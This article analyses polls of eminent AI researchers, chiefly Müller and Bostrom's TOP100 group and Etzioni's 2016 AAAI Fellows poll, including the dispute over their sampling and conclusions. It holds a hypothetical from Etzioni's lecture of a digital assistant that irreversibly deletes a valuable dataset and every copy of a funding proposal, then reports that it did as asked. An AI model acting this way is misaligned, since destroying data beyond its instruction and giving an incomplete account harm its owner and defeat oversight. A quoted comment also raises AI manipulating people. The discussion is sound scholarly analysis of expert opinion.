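# Polls of senior and highly cited AI researchers about the future of AI

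## Why poll only eminent researchers, and how they are chosen

Surveys about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to ask people who work in the field when machines will match human workers, whether they will go on to surpass them, and whether that would be good or bad for humanity. The largest are broad surveys, which go to everyone who published at certain conferences or in certain journals. A few organisers have instead polled only eminent researchers, on the view that the leaders of a science know it best. A group of respondents chosen for an honour, a citation rank or a personal reputation is an elite sample.

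Two samples of eminent researchers are especially well known. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, including the 100 most cited living authors in AI, a group they called TOP100. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that 29 of the 100 answered. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question to 193 of its Fellows on behalf of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. Eighty replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019).

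### The quarrel of 2014–16

Both polls became part of the same dispute over the risks of AI. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might follow if people built an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He drew on the pooled answers of all four groups, which gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates voiced similar worries in public, and critics began to question their credentials. A 2015 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, pointed out that none of the three was an AI researcher and quoted Etzioni on what "actual AI researchers" thought.

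People who shared Bostrom's worry also cited eminent researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wrote *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) for the World Economic Forum. He began with the views of "the world's top-cited living AI scientists" and left out the other three groups.

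Bostrom spoke at AAAI's conference in Phoenix in 2016. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) wrote that he could not remember a speaker who had caused more controversy there in recent years. On a panel afterward, Etzioni got a sympathetic laugh when he remarked that the talk had contained no data, though he conceded that this was because of the subject.

The question went out to the Fellows a few weeks later, and Etzioni published the answers that September in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He described Bostrom's evidence as coming from groups such as the attendees of a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki and the members of a Greek AI association, and called the Fellows "leading researchers in the field". He did not mention TOP100. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and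 himself a Fellow, objected to this omission in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Like Etzioni, they appealed to the eminence of the people polled, writing that Bostrom had asked the people who should know, since he had asked the 100 most cited.

### Sampling frames

Every survey draws its recipients from a list, which statisticians call the sampling frame. Examples include AAAI's list of Fellows and a conference's author list. Someone who is not on the list has no influence on the result, however much they know.

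The choice of list matters because opinions about AI differ widely between research communities. Müller and Bostrom gave all four of their groups the same questionnaire. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person, and asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of its arrival. The median answer was 90 percent among attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, the branch of the field that tries to build general-purpose intelligence directly, and 55 percent among members of the Greek AI association. The average probability given for an existential catastrophe was 24 percent in the Oxford group and 6 percent in the Greek group.

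The pooled result still depends on which groups were polled. The Oxford conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers, more than any other group, and their median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2040. The medians of the other three groups ranged from 2048 to 2050. The pooled median was also 2040, and Bostrom used that figure in his book, from which it reached the newspapers. Without the Oxford group, it would have been between 2048 and 2050.

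The gap can be even wider between experts and non-experts. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to authors from two AI conferences, robotics experts, and readers of a news website. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the roboticists, and 2039 among the readers.

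### Honours, citation counts and invitations

The simplest way for an organiser to poll only eminent researchers is to use a learned society's rule for eminence. AAAI started its Fellows programme in 1990 to recognise significant and sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. Members nominate candidates each February, and a committee of nine Fellows, chaired by the society's immediate past president, chooses among them. A third of the committee changes every year. It generally elects five to ten people a year, though recent classes have been larger (16 in 2025 and 12 in 2026). AAAI also accepts long service to the society as grounds for election, and none of its published criteria concerns a candidate's judgement about the future.

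AAAI's list of elected Fellows shows how such a procedure shapes a sampling frame over time. By 2016 the society had elected 304 people, including those who had since died. It elected 164 of them in the first five years, 74 in 1990 alone, and no class from 1995 to 2016 had more than nine members. Some early Fellows had died by the time of Etzioni's poll, so the early classes probably made up a smaller share of the 193 than these totals suggest. Even so, a great many of the Fellows had made their names by the early 1990s, with work in areas such as expert systems, planning and knowledge representation.

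Deep learning, the family of neural-network methods behind most of the recent advances, was thinly represented among the Fellows in 2016. Geoffrey Hinton had been a Fellow from the first year, but Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun became Fellows only in 2020, and David Silver, honoured for applying deep learning to games, in 2022, so the 2016 poll could not have included them. The United Nations, in *Panel Members*, now describes Bengio as the world's most cited computer scientist.

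A citation ranking selects researchers without a committee. For TOP100, Müller and Bostrom took the top authors in AI from Microsoft Academic Search, a database of scholarly papers, as it stood in May 2013. They removed those who had died, went further down the list to bring the total back to 100, and searched the web for e-mail addresses. They ranked authors by citations in all years, which measures accumulated influence and can lag behind the current state of a fast-moving field by a decade or more. For example, a researcher whose old papers had received 200 citations a year for 30 years would have 6,000 and rank above a newcomer with 3,000 from three years at 1,000 a year, even though the newcomer was now cited five times as often. Counting only the last few years would reverse their order.

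Müller and Bostrom described the group as "senior and older than the average academic", with the United States strongly represented. The strong US representation, as well as the seniority, may affect the group's forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines HLMI as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the broad surveys they ran in 2022 and 2023, and in an earlier one from 2016, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Selecting researchers by a ranking that happens to favour Americans could therefore make the forecast dates later for reasons unrelated to eminence.

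Personal invitation is the most flexible method and the hardest to check. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 people for which they sought the prominent experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. The panel includes top-cited AI scientists, but also economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

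Polls can also recruit participants through personal contacts. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, ten of whom came through professional connections and recommendations from earlier interviewees. The interviewers cared more about whether people had thought about self-improving AI than about whether they were famous, and they tried to offset the bias in this recruitment by asking interviewees to suggest someone who might disagree with them. Another team would still find this method harder to repeat than a citation search or a selection from the list of Fellows, because it depends on the interviewers' own contacts.

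### The case for asking the eminent

Supporters of elite samples argue that a person who has spent decades on machine learning or robotics knows better than a physicist or an entrepreneur what current methods cannot do, and has probably tried some of the obvious remedies. Etzioni used the phrase "the people who should really know" in his subtitle.

Older researchers have also learned from experience to be wary of excitement. Conitzer traces the field's caution to its history. Early programs did well on toy problems and researchers made large promises, but the methods failed to scale, and the field's funding and reputation collapsed in what became known as an "AI winter". The same cycle later repeated. Researchers had also considered chess a great test of machine intelligence, but the techniques that beat the human champions were of little use for anything else. Someone who remembers these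 episodes may be slower to treat an impressive demonstration as a general advance.

Conitzer also gives a counter-example. Most AI and machine-learning researchers dismissed the line of work that led to deep learning until the few who persisted with it began to get striking results. Experience of failed promises helps researchers when the next promise also fails, but it can lead them to dismiss work that will succeed.

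Enthusiasts can also skew a broader poll. Walsh observed that the AGI conference-goers in Müller and Bostrom's survey were the most likely to reply, at 64 percent against 31 percent overall, and that they typically expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than the other respondents. By his count, only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. A list based on honours or citations limits this bias because it does not select people for their interest in the question.

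This is a good reason to avoid recruiting at AGI conferences, but a weaker reason to recruit only eminent researchers, since a broad sample would avoid the same problem. An earlier survey by Grace and others drew on authors at major AI conferences, whether or not they were eminent, and the blog Slate Star Codex welcomed it because it did not oversample "weird futurist conferences".

Another reason to poll eminent researchers is their influence. Ministers and journalists consult well-known scientists, so it is useful to know what these scientists think, whether or not they are right. Murphy and colleagues chose their panel partly for this reason.

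### Opinion and forecast

That last argument reflects a confusion, found throughout the debate, between what the leaders of AI believe and what will happen. A poll measures the leaders' opinion well if its results match the answers everyone on the list would have given, even if later events prove that opinion wrong. A forecast has to match what happens, so it could fail even if all 193 Fellows had replied and agreed.

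Müller and Bostrom stressed that they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. But a paragraph later they argued that research on the impact of superintelligence should begin because experts think it is likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity. (They added a more modest argument that needs no survey, which is that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop or that superintelligent systems will be benign.) Etzioni similarly relied on expert opinion to argue in the opposite direction. He conceded that surveys have limited scientific value, but then concluded that the available data, which were the Fellows' opinions, did not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon.

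Muehlhauser opened his article for the World Economic Forum with the most cited scientists, but he warned readers not to rely on them too heavily. He wrote that such people are experts at building practical AI systems, not at long-term forecasting, and that their record of predicting progress is mixed at best. Grace and colleagues give much the same warning about their own broad survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, likewise treats expert surveys as evidence about the distribution of beliefs among researchers and how those beliefs change. A poll meant to find out what leading researchers think has to select for eminence. Using their opinions as a forecast would require evidence that eminent researchers predict better than ordinary ones, and neither a fellowship nor a citation count provides that evidence.

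An elite sample tends to be older, because the leaders of most sciences are fairly old. This doesn't matter in a poll of what the leaders think, but it may make a forecast less accurate if researchers who made their names with earlier methods misjudge the newer ones. A small sample is a problem in either case. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents in 2023, but only 29 of the 100 researchers in TOP100 replied. Each of them accounts for more than 3 percent of that group's answers, and the 71 who did not reply may have held different views.

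Elite polls are also difficult to compare with broad surveys because their organisers have often written their own questions. Etzioni asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence" and offered four answers, from "in the next 10 years" to "never". Müller and Bostrom had asked for the years by which HLMI, a lower bar, would reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability. Walsh tried to compare the two and found that the results looked similar if Etzioni's question was taken to mean a 90 percent probability, but it is unclear from the wording whether the Fellows read it that way.

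## The 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni arranged the poll while he was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle. AI2's profile, *Oren Etzioni*, lists him as an AAAI Fellow, so he was polling his peers. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, describes two ways he tried to make the debate more realistic. One was a contest in which AI2 offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science test. Thousands of teams entered, and none scored above 60 percent. The other was the poll, which was meant to find out what the field's leaders expected.

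### One question and 80 answers

In March 2016, AAAI sent the Fellows a single anonymous question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The introduction to the question cited Bostrom's book and his definition of superintelligence, an intellect that would far outdo any person in fields including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". The Fellows seem to have chosen among four answers, which AI Impacts lists with the percentage who chose each. Eighty Fellows replied, so the number who chose each answer can be calculated from the percentages.

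| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Respondents could not give a year or a probability, and the poll had no "don't know" option. The most popular answer covers every date after early 2041, so it is impossible to calculate a median year. In AI Impacts' table comparing similar surveys, the date columns are blank in Etzioni's row.

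Etzioni's question also named Bostrom in its first words, only weeks after Bostrom's talk had divided the AAAI conference in Phoenix. Müller and Bostrom had coined a new term for their own survey because they did not want people to connect it with a particular camp, as they might have if it had used a word like "singularity". Nobody has tested whether naming Bostrom changed any answers, but at least one Fellow used the comments to attack him.

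Walsh names Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among the respondents. Hinton is known for neural networks, Feigenbaum for expert systems and Brooks for robots, so the replies came from more than one school of AI research. Stuart Russell later said he had also responded. In the same month as the poll, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game far harder for computers than chess. Even so, no Fellow who replied expected superintelligence within ten years.

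Etzioni published some of the Fellows' comments with the results, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprints three of them. One Fellow wrote: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another noted that the human brain has had millions of years to evolve, and argued that single-purpose programs can rival people but the world isn't divided into single-purpose problems. A third called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" whose institute exists to find threats to humanity, and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI.

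The open-ended answer covered a wide range of forecasts, since a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years would have ticked the same box as the Fellow who wrote the first comment. Carmichael writes that many respondents would have answered "several centuries" if they could have, but does not say how many. Only the second comment gives a reason for doubt, and it is close to Etzioni's own. He told Carmichael that superhuman performance on narrow tasks does not carry over to a broad range of them. The comment about Donald Trump contains no forecast. All three comments are sceptical, but they do not show how common these views were among the 80 respondents.

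### Etzioni's argument

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Bostrom's main evidence about when human-level AI will arrive comes from surveys, and those surveys went to the wrong people.
2. AAAI's Fellows are the right people to ask.
3. Of the Fellows who replied, 92.5 percent expect superintelligence in more than 25 years or never.
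4. Anything more than 25 years away lies beyond the foreseeable horizon.
5. So the experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

According to the subtitle of Etzioni's article, few of the people who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity". Etzioni also drew a weaker conclusion, quoted in Nature World News' *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that the available data do not support predictions that superintelligence is "on the foreseeable horizon". This conclusion is about timing, and it follows from the answers if one accepts 25 years as the horizon. The article's title makes a claim about danger, as does the milder title under which AI Impacts cites it, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*.

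The stronger claim spread more easily. BioEdge asked what experts think of malign superintelligence and answered "Not much". KMWorld's *Picked up from the podium* reported the percentages from a conference talk. It presented them as evidence on whether AI would eventually take over the world and called them "a comforting result".

### Who had asked the right people?

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that autumn. They objected that Etzioni had left out TOP100. Echoing his subtitle, they added that he "did not ask anyone at all" whether AI is a threat to humanity.

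Both sides described Bostrom's survey selectively. Dafoe and Russell did not mention in their reply that 141 of the 170 answers came from outside TOP100. Etzioni named the participants in the Thessaloniki conference and the members of the Greek AI association, who were poor examples of a biased source. Müller and Bostrom describe the conference participants as mostly theorists, often critical of claims that AI will progress easily. One of the keynote speakers, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, was a famous critic of AI and refused to fill in the questionnaire because he thought it biased towards imminent superintelligence. The Greek association admits only published researchers.

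The two groups also did not give unusually early dates for HLMI, which Müller and Bostrom define as AI that can do most jobs as well as an ordinary person. If Etzioni wanted to show that enthusiasts had made Bostrom's pooled date earlier, he should have pointed to the people at the Oxford conferences.

Dafoe and Russell's more basic objection was that Bostrom's case does not depend on early dates. Bostrom had written that he was not arguing that a breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict precisely when one would happen. He even thought the survey medians gave too little weight to late arrival. His book is about what would follow if people did build a superintelligence. The danger, according to Dafoe and Russell, is that people might deploy a system more intelligent than those who specified its objectives, and that its behaviour could be unpredictable and impossible to reverse.

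Dafoe and Russell were right about the book, but Etzioni was also complaining about the news coverage. The poll is a fair answer to a newspaper that had left its readers expecting superintelligence soon, since only six of the 80 Fellows expected it within 25 years. Dafoe and Russell insisted that people can warn of a long-term risk without calling it imminent, as they said Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had done.

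### Adding up the answers

The figure of 92.5 percent is correct, but it combines the 54 Fellows who expected superintelligence, though in more than 25 years, with the 20 who expected it never to come. It is equally valid to add the 54 to the six who gave an earlier date, which makes 60 of 80. Dafoe and Russell did this and remarked that Etzioni's headline could have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

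Their headline goes too far as well. To expect something is not to think it inevitable, and a Fellow who was merely unsure may have ticked "more than 25 years" as the least committal box on offer. The answers support a duller statement: most of the Fellows who replied expected superintelligence eventually, and very few expected it soon. (How far one can extend this to the 113 who did not reply is a separate matter.)

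Etzioni also chose the 25-year horizon himself and treated anything beyond it as unforeseeable. Fellows could choose the answer beyond 25 years without agreeing with him about that. Dafoe and Russell called it a trap, because anyone could have predicted that most respondents would choose that answer. They argued that, by the same logic, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

The comparison with global warming refutes a general rule that dangers more than 25 years away deserve no attention, but it is weaker evidence that superintelligence deserves attention. By 2016 scientists could measure global warming and knew its mechanism, while no superintelligence existed to measure.

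### From a late date to a lack of danger

The argument is weakest where it draws a conclusion about danger from answers about timing, because Etzioni had not asked the Fellows whether they were worried. Russell was worried even though he had answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe wrote that he had contributed to the survey "only to see his response being completely misconstrued".

Russell had also expressed his worry well before the poll. He had answered Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire too, and PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* includes a signed remark from him. In it he called current progress rapid, told his field "It is time to grow up," and said he expected AI to be harder to manage and control than engineered organisms.

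One such respondent is enough to show that a late date and serious concern can go together, but not how many other Fellows felt the same. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni's conclusion would surprise "presumably many other respondents", which is a reasonable guess. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post published on the blog Slate Star Codex before the poll, profiles another Fellow, David McAllester, who thought it inevitable that automated machines would one day design better versions of themselves. Whether he was among the 80 respondents is not public.

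Etzioni's inference holds only for the 20 Fellows who answered "never". They have no reason to fear a superintelligence that they think will not exist, though they might still fear weaker systems. The poll does not show whether the other 60 fear superintelligence, so it supports the title of Etzioni's article for only a quarter of the people who replied.

For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Dafoe and others presented machine-learning researchers with Russell's account of the risk and asked them directly how important a problem it was. Most rated it at least moderately important. The respondents were conference authors, not Fellows, and had just read the argument in the survey, so the result cannot replace the missing answers from Fellows. But it makes it hard to assume that researchers who expect a long wait are unconcerned.

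### Does a distant danger need early work?

Suppose superintelligence is 40 years away. If learning to control it would take 30 years, the work has to start within ten. If it would take five, the work can wait 35 years. The gap between these two durations is what matters for policy, but the Fellows gave a rough answer only about when superintelligence will arrive.

Luke Muehlhauser had made this point two years earlier in his article for the World Economic Forum. He expected superintelligence later than the most cited AI scientists did, but he wanted safety work to begin at once because it might take decades.

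Etzioni's own opinion was closer to Russell's than his article suggested. In Carmichael's *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, he calls malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more. He admired Bostrom's research centre, though he disagreed with many of Bostrom's conclusions, and he thought that investigating the risk had merit but was not urgent. He and Russell both thought the danger was more than 25 years away and worth studying. They disagreed about how soon the work was needed, which the poll had not asked the Fellows.

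Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions often overlook how AI could prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense, writing that a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns is not forgetting that power stations produce electricity. They added that Bostrom expects enormous benefits if people succeed in controlling AI. The benefits have no bearing on whether experts think AI is dangerous, but they do matter to anyone deciding whether to slow it down, since a delay would mean deaths that better medicine or safer cars might have prevented.

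Near the end of their reply, Dafoe and Russell cited Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against trusting a great scientist who says that something will not happen, but it is a single case, picked because it turned out so badly, and it doesn't show how often such people are wrong. It is also in tension with Dafoe and Russell's earlier appeal to the 100 most cited researchers as the people who should know. If Rutherford's eminence did not make him a good forecaster, a high citation count may not make someone one either.

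### The claim about a 15 percent chance

Dafoe and Russell cited Müller and Bostrom's survey to show that experts do see a threat. They wrote that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level AI on humanity would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Their preceding sentence mentions only the 100 most cited researchers, so "the respondents" must mean the 29 people in TOP100 who answered.

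Müller and Bostrom's paper does not confirm or refute this, because it reports only the average probability each group gave to each outcome. The TOP100 group gave an average of 13 percent to "on balance bad" and 8 percent to "extremely bad", or 21 percent together. For all 170 answers, the total was 31 percent.

An average of 21 percent is consistent with the claim, but also with very different sets of answers. If 15 of the 29 respondents had said 15 percent and the other 14 had said about 27, the average would be 21 and all of them would have met the threshold. If ten had said 61 percent and the other 19 had said zero, the average would be the same, but only about a third would have met it. Even three respondents at or near 100 percent could produce that average with everyone else below 15.

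Verifying the claim would require the individual answers, because the published averages are not enough. Müller and Bostrom said in their paper that they had put the raw data on a companion website, so Dafoe and Russell, who refer to a "detailed analysis" of their own, may well have counted the answers there. The text of the PT-AI results page now has a reference to the paper but no figures. The claim is plausible and most naturally describes TOP100.

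Even if the 21 percent figure is accurate, it is a weaker answer to Etzioni than it looks. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, so the probabilities leave out any doubt about whether it will. More than half of the 21 percent was for "on balance bad", which covers outcomes much less severe than a threat to humanity's survival. Still, Müller and Bostrom had asked the most cited researchers about harm, which Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about.

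### Etzioni's response

Etzioni answered on 2 November 2016 in a short note beneath the reply, welcoming what he saw as agreement on three points. The first was that everyone should avoid personal attacks. He apologised for having quoted the Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by e-mail. The second was that scientists should judge statements about the risk of AI by data. He called this the key point of his article, which he said had offered "unique data". The third was that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. Etzioni said this had been a major concern of his, which a recent White House report on AI had eased somewhat.

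Etzioni's apology was a real concession, but he did not answer the main objections. He did not explain why he had omitted TOP100, or how a question about dates could show what the Fellows thought about danger. His data were indeed unique, since nobody else had polled the Fellows on superintelligence, but they only covered timing. He acknowledged that he and his critics still differed on many details and concluded that "time will tell".

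### What Etzioni said later

Etzioni's public remarks in 2016 differed on how distant the danger was. He spoke to Carmichael of 50 or 100 years and more. In an interview with GeekWire the same year, he called the existential risk "way overblown", put it hundreds of years in the future, and said an asteroid was much more likely to wipe out life on Earth. A reader could take the first remark as support for a modest research programme and the second as an argument against one.

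A year later, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni (2017) made a fuller argument that did not rely on the poll. He distinguished intelligence from autonomy and argued that people should fear autonomy more. AlphaGo played Go brilliantly but could not decide to play anything else, while a computer virus has no intelligence but does harm because it can spread by itself. He proposed an "impregnable" off switch for every AI system and wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, such as cars and toys, but not research. He opposed slowing AI down in the United States because China had declared that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

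One of Etzioni's examples is close to the danger that Dafoe and Russell had described. He imagined telling a digital assistant to free up space on his hard drive. It deletes a dataset that took years to assemble, along with every copy of a funding proposal, and reports that it has done as he asked. Etzioni used the story to show that machines lack common sense, but the assistant also carries out an objective its owner specified badly, with results he cannot undo. Dafoe and Russell feared the same kind of failure in a system more intelligent than its owner, which might be much harder to switch off.

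In 2020 Etzioni published another article in MIT Technology Review, *How to know if AI is about to destroy civilization*. He proposed watching for "canaries", developments that would warn of human-level AI as a dying canary warns miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. He expected that after one of these developments occurred, people would still have plenty of time to design off switches and decide what AI must not do.

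This adds a premise that his 2016 argument lacked. If a warning will come early enough, a person can believe in the danger and still see no need to hurry. He remained wary of excitement. Discussing the language model GPT-3 with Stanford HAI that October, he recalled that in his roughly 30 years in the field there had always been some technique that raised overblown expectations, such as expert systems.

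Etzioni's critics doubted that the canaries offered much reassurance. The forum summary's author suggested that anyone who had deployed self-driving cars and AI doctors would already have solved limited versions of the safety problem, but that those solutions might not scale up to general AI. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objected to his claim that he was asking an empirical question while Bostrom was speculating. Bostrom and others had already asked what would give warning of superintelligence, and they had not reached a consensus. Etzioni's reassurance also depends on how long after the warning human-level AI would arrive and how long the safeguards would take to build, and he had not asked the Fellows to forecast either.

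## The 100 most cited authors in the 2012–13 survey

When Dafoe and Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review, they relied on 29 questionnaires from the most cited authors in AI, a group labeled TOP100. Müller and Bostrom had surveyed this group to learn what "the best experts" thought about human-level AI. They also put the same questions to three other groups whose members did not have to be famous. Readers can therefore compare TOP100's answers with those of less prominent researchers, which they can't do with Etzioni's poll because he surveyed only Fellows.

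### Four groups, one questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom first contacted people who had attended their own conferences. In November 2012 they wrote to the 88 participants of "Philosophy and Theory of AI" (PT-AI), which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki more than a year earlier. The 111 people at the two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) heard about the survey at the meeting that December and received it about ten days later. In April 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent it to the mailing list of the Greek AI association (EETN), which had about 250 members. They contacted the 100 most cited authors (TOP100) last, using the citation ranking as of May.

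Müller and Bostrom sent a single invitation to people who belonged to more than one group, but counted their answer in each group. An author in TOP100 who had also been to Oxford, for example, would count towards both groups' results. The 170 answers therefore probably come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

The ranking behind TOP100 favoured long careers. Its source, Microsoft Academic Search, probably made this worse because it had almost stopped adding new papers. Orduña-Malea, Ayllón and colleagues (2014) found that it had indexed 2,346,228 documents for 2010 but only 8,147 for 2013. It therefore also lacked the citations in the missing papers, so a researcher whose work had just begun to attract attention would have ranked too low.

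Even so, some readers thought TOP100 was the best sample available. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, reviewed the surveys and found three common faults: participants were mostly not AI scientists, were mostly HLMI researchers and enthusiasts, or were not selected by an objective criterion. It concluded that only TOP100 avoided all three, and it reported only that group's dates. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, posted the same review on its site. The Greek association arguably avoids these faults too, since it admits only published AI researchers and has no particular attachment to HLMI, though only a tenth of its members replied.

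### The invitation and the questions

In their letter to TOP100, Müller and Bostrom invited each professor to take part "given your prominence in the field of artificial intelligence" and explained that they wanted to learn how the 100 most cited people in the field saw its progress. They asked for a reply even from those who thought the exercise "futile or misguided". They also disclosed that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

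That title partly undid Müller and Bostrom's effort to avoid loaded terms, since anyone who read the letter first would have seen "superintelligence" and "dangers" before the questions. The effect was probably weaker than that of Etzioni's reference to the same book in 2016, because the book did not yet exist in 2013 and, as the two men assumed, most of TOP100 had never heard of either of them.

The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". It then had four questions about the future:

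1. Which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI? Müller and Bostrom put this first partly to make people think about what HLMI would require before they gave a date.
2. By what year would HLMI be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely, if science continued without major disruption? Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never".
3. Supposing HLMI existed, how likely was it that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within 30?
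4. Supposing HLMI existed, how good or bad would it be for humanity in the long run? Respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

In comments preserved on the PT-AI website, several respondents complained about the definition. One pointed out that "most professions" is an easier target if "scientist" counts as a single profession than if every speciality counts separately. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most". The ambiguity makes the dates harder to interpret, but it matters less for comparing the groups, because they all had the same definition.

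### Results by group

In the table, the years and the chances of superintelligence are medians. The chances of a bad or extremely bad outcome are means.

| Group | Replies | HLMI 10% likely | HLMI 50% likely | HLMI 90% likely | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% | 17% | 18% |
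| AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% | 13% | 18% |

The most cited authors gave dates for HLMI close to those of the other groups. They gave 2050 as the date for an even chance, the same as the Greek association, two years later than PT-AI and ten years later than the AGI conference-goers. Their 90 percent date was earlier than those of PT-AI and the Greek association, so they were not consistently the most cautious group.

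The gap between TOP100 and the AGI group looks even smaller in the means. The mean year for an even chance of HLMI was 2072 in TOP100 and 2073 in the AGI group, because a minority in each group gave very late dates. A mean is a poor guide to such answers, since one person choosing the year 5000 would add about a century to the average of 29 answers. But the means show that some people at the AGI conferences expected a very long wait. Answers in TOP100 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 110 years.

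Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of these averages. Across all four groups, two people answered "never" for a 10 percent chance of HLMI, seven for 50 percent and 28 for 90 percent. Counting those 28 as later than any year would probably push the pooled 90 percent date beyond 2075. The paper does not break the 28 down by group, so the effect on TOP100's 90 percent date of 2070 is unknown.

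### A slower step to superintelligence

TOP100 differed much more from the AGI conference attendees on what would happen after HLMI. Its median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI was 50 percent, the lowest of any group, while the attendees' median was 90 percent.

Summaries of the survey tended to leave out this uncertainty. Muehlhauser, who used only TOP100 in his article for the World Economic Forum, wrote that AI scientists "expect" superintelligence to follow HLMI within a few decades, but the median estimate was 50 percent, meaning the typical respondent thought this was as likely as not.

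Someone in TOP100 who gave the median answer to both questions would see a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50 percent chance that superintelligence follows within 30 years. If the speed of the second step does not depend on when HLMI arrives, a rough calculation gives at least a 25 percent chance of superintelligence by 2080. The true figure is higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2050 and lead to superintelligence before 2080. The same calculation for the AGI group gives at least a 45 percent chance by 2070. The two groups therefore disagree much more about superintelligence than about HLMI, for which their median dates are ten years apart.

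### Less extreme outcomes

The most cited authors gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 percent, against 18 percent for all respondents and 24 percent for the AGI group. They gave "on balance good" 40 percent, more than any group gave to any other outcome. They gave the two extreme outcomes a combined 28 percent, compared with 52 percent in the AGI group, so they seem to have expected HLMI to have less extreme effects, good or bad. Still, 8 percent is about one chance in 12, so they don't seem to have dismissed the risk.

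The comments give some idea of the reasoning behind such numbers, although the website does not show which group each writer belonged to. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich doubted that anyone would have an incentive to build HLMI with broad freedom to act. He thought the chief danger was that machines might manipulate people, but he doubted this would happen because it would require several systems with different owners to collude. His argument is a reason to expect little harm even if HLMI comes soon.

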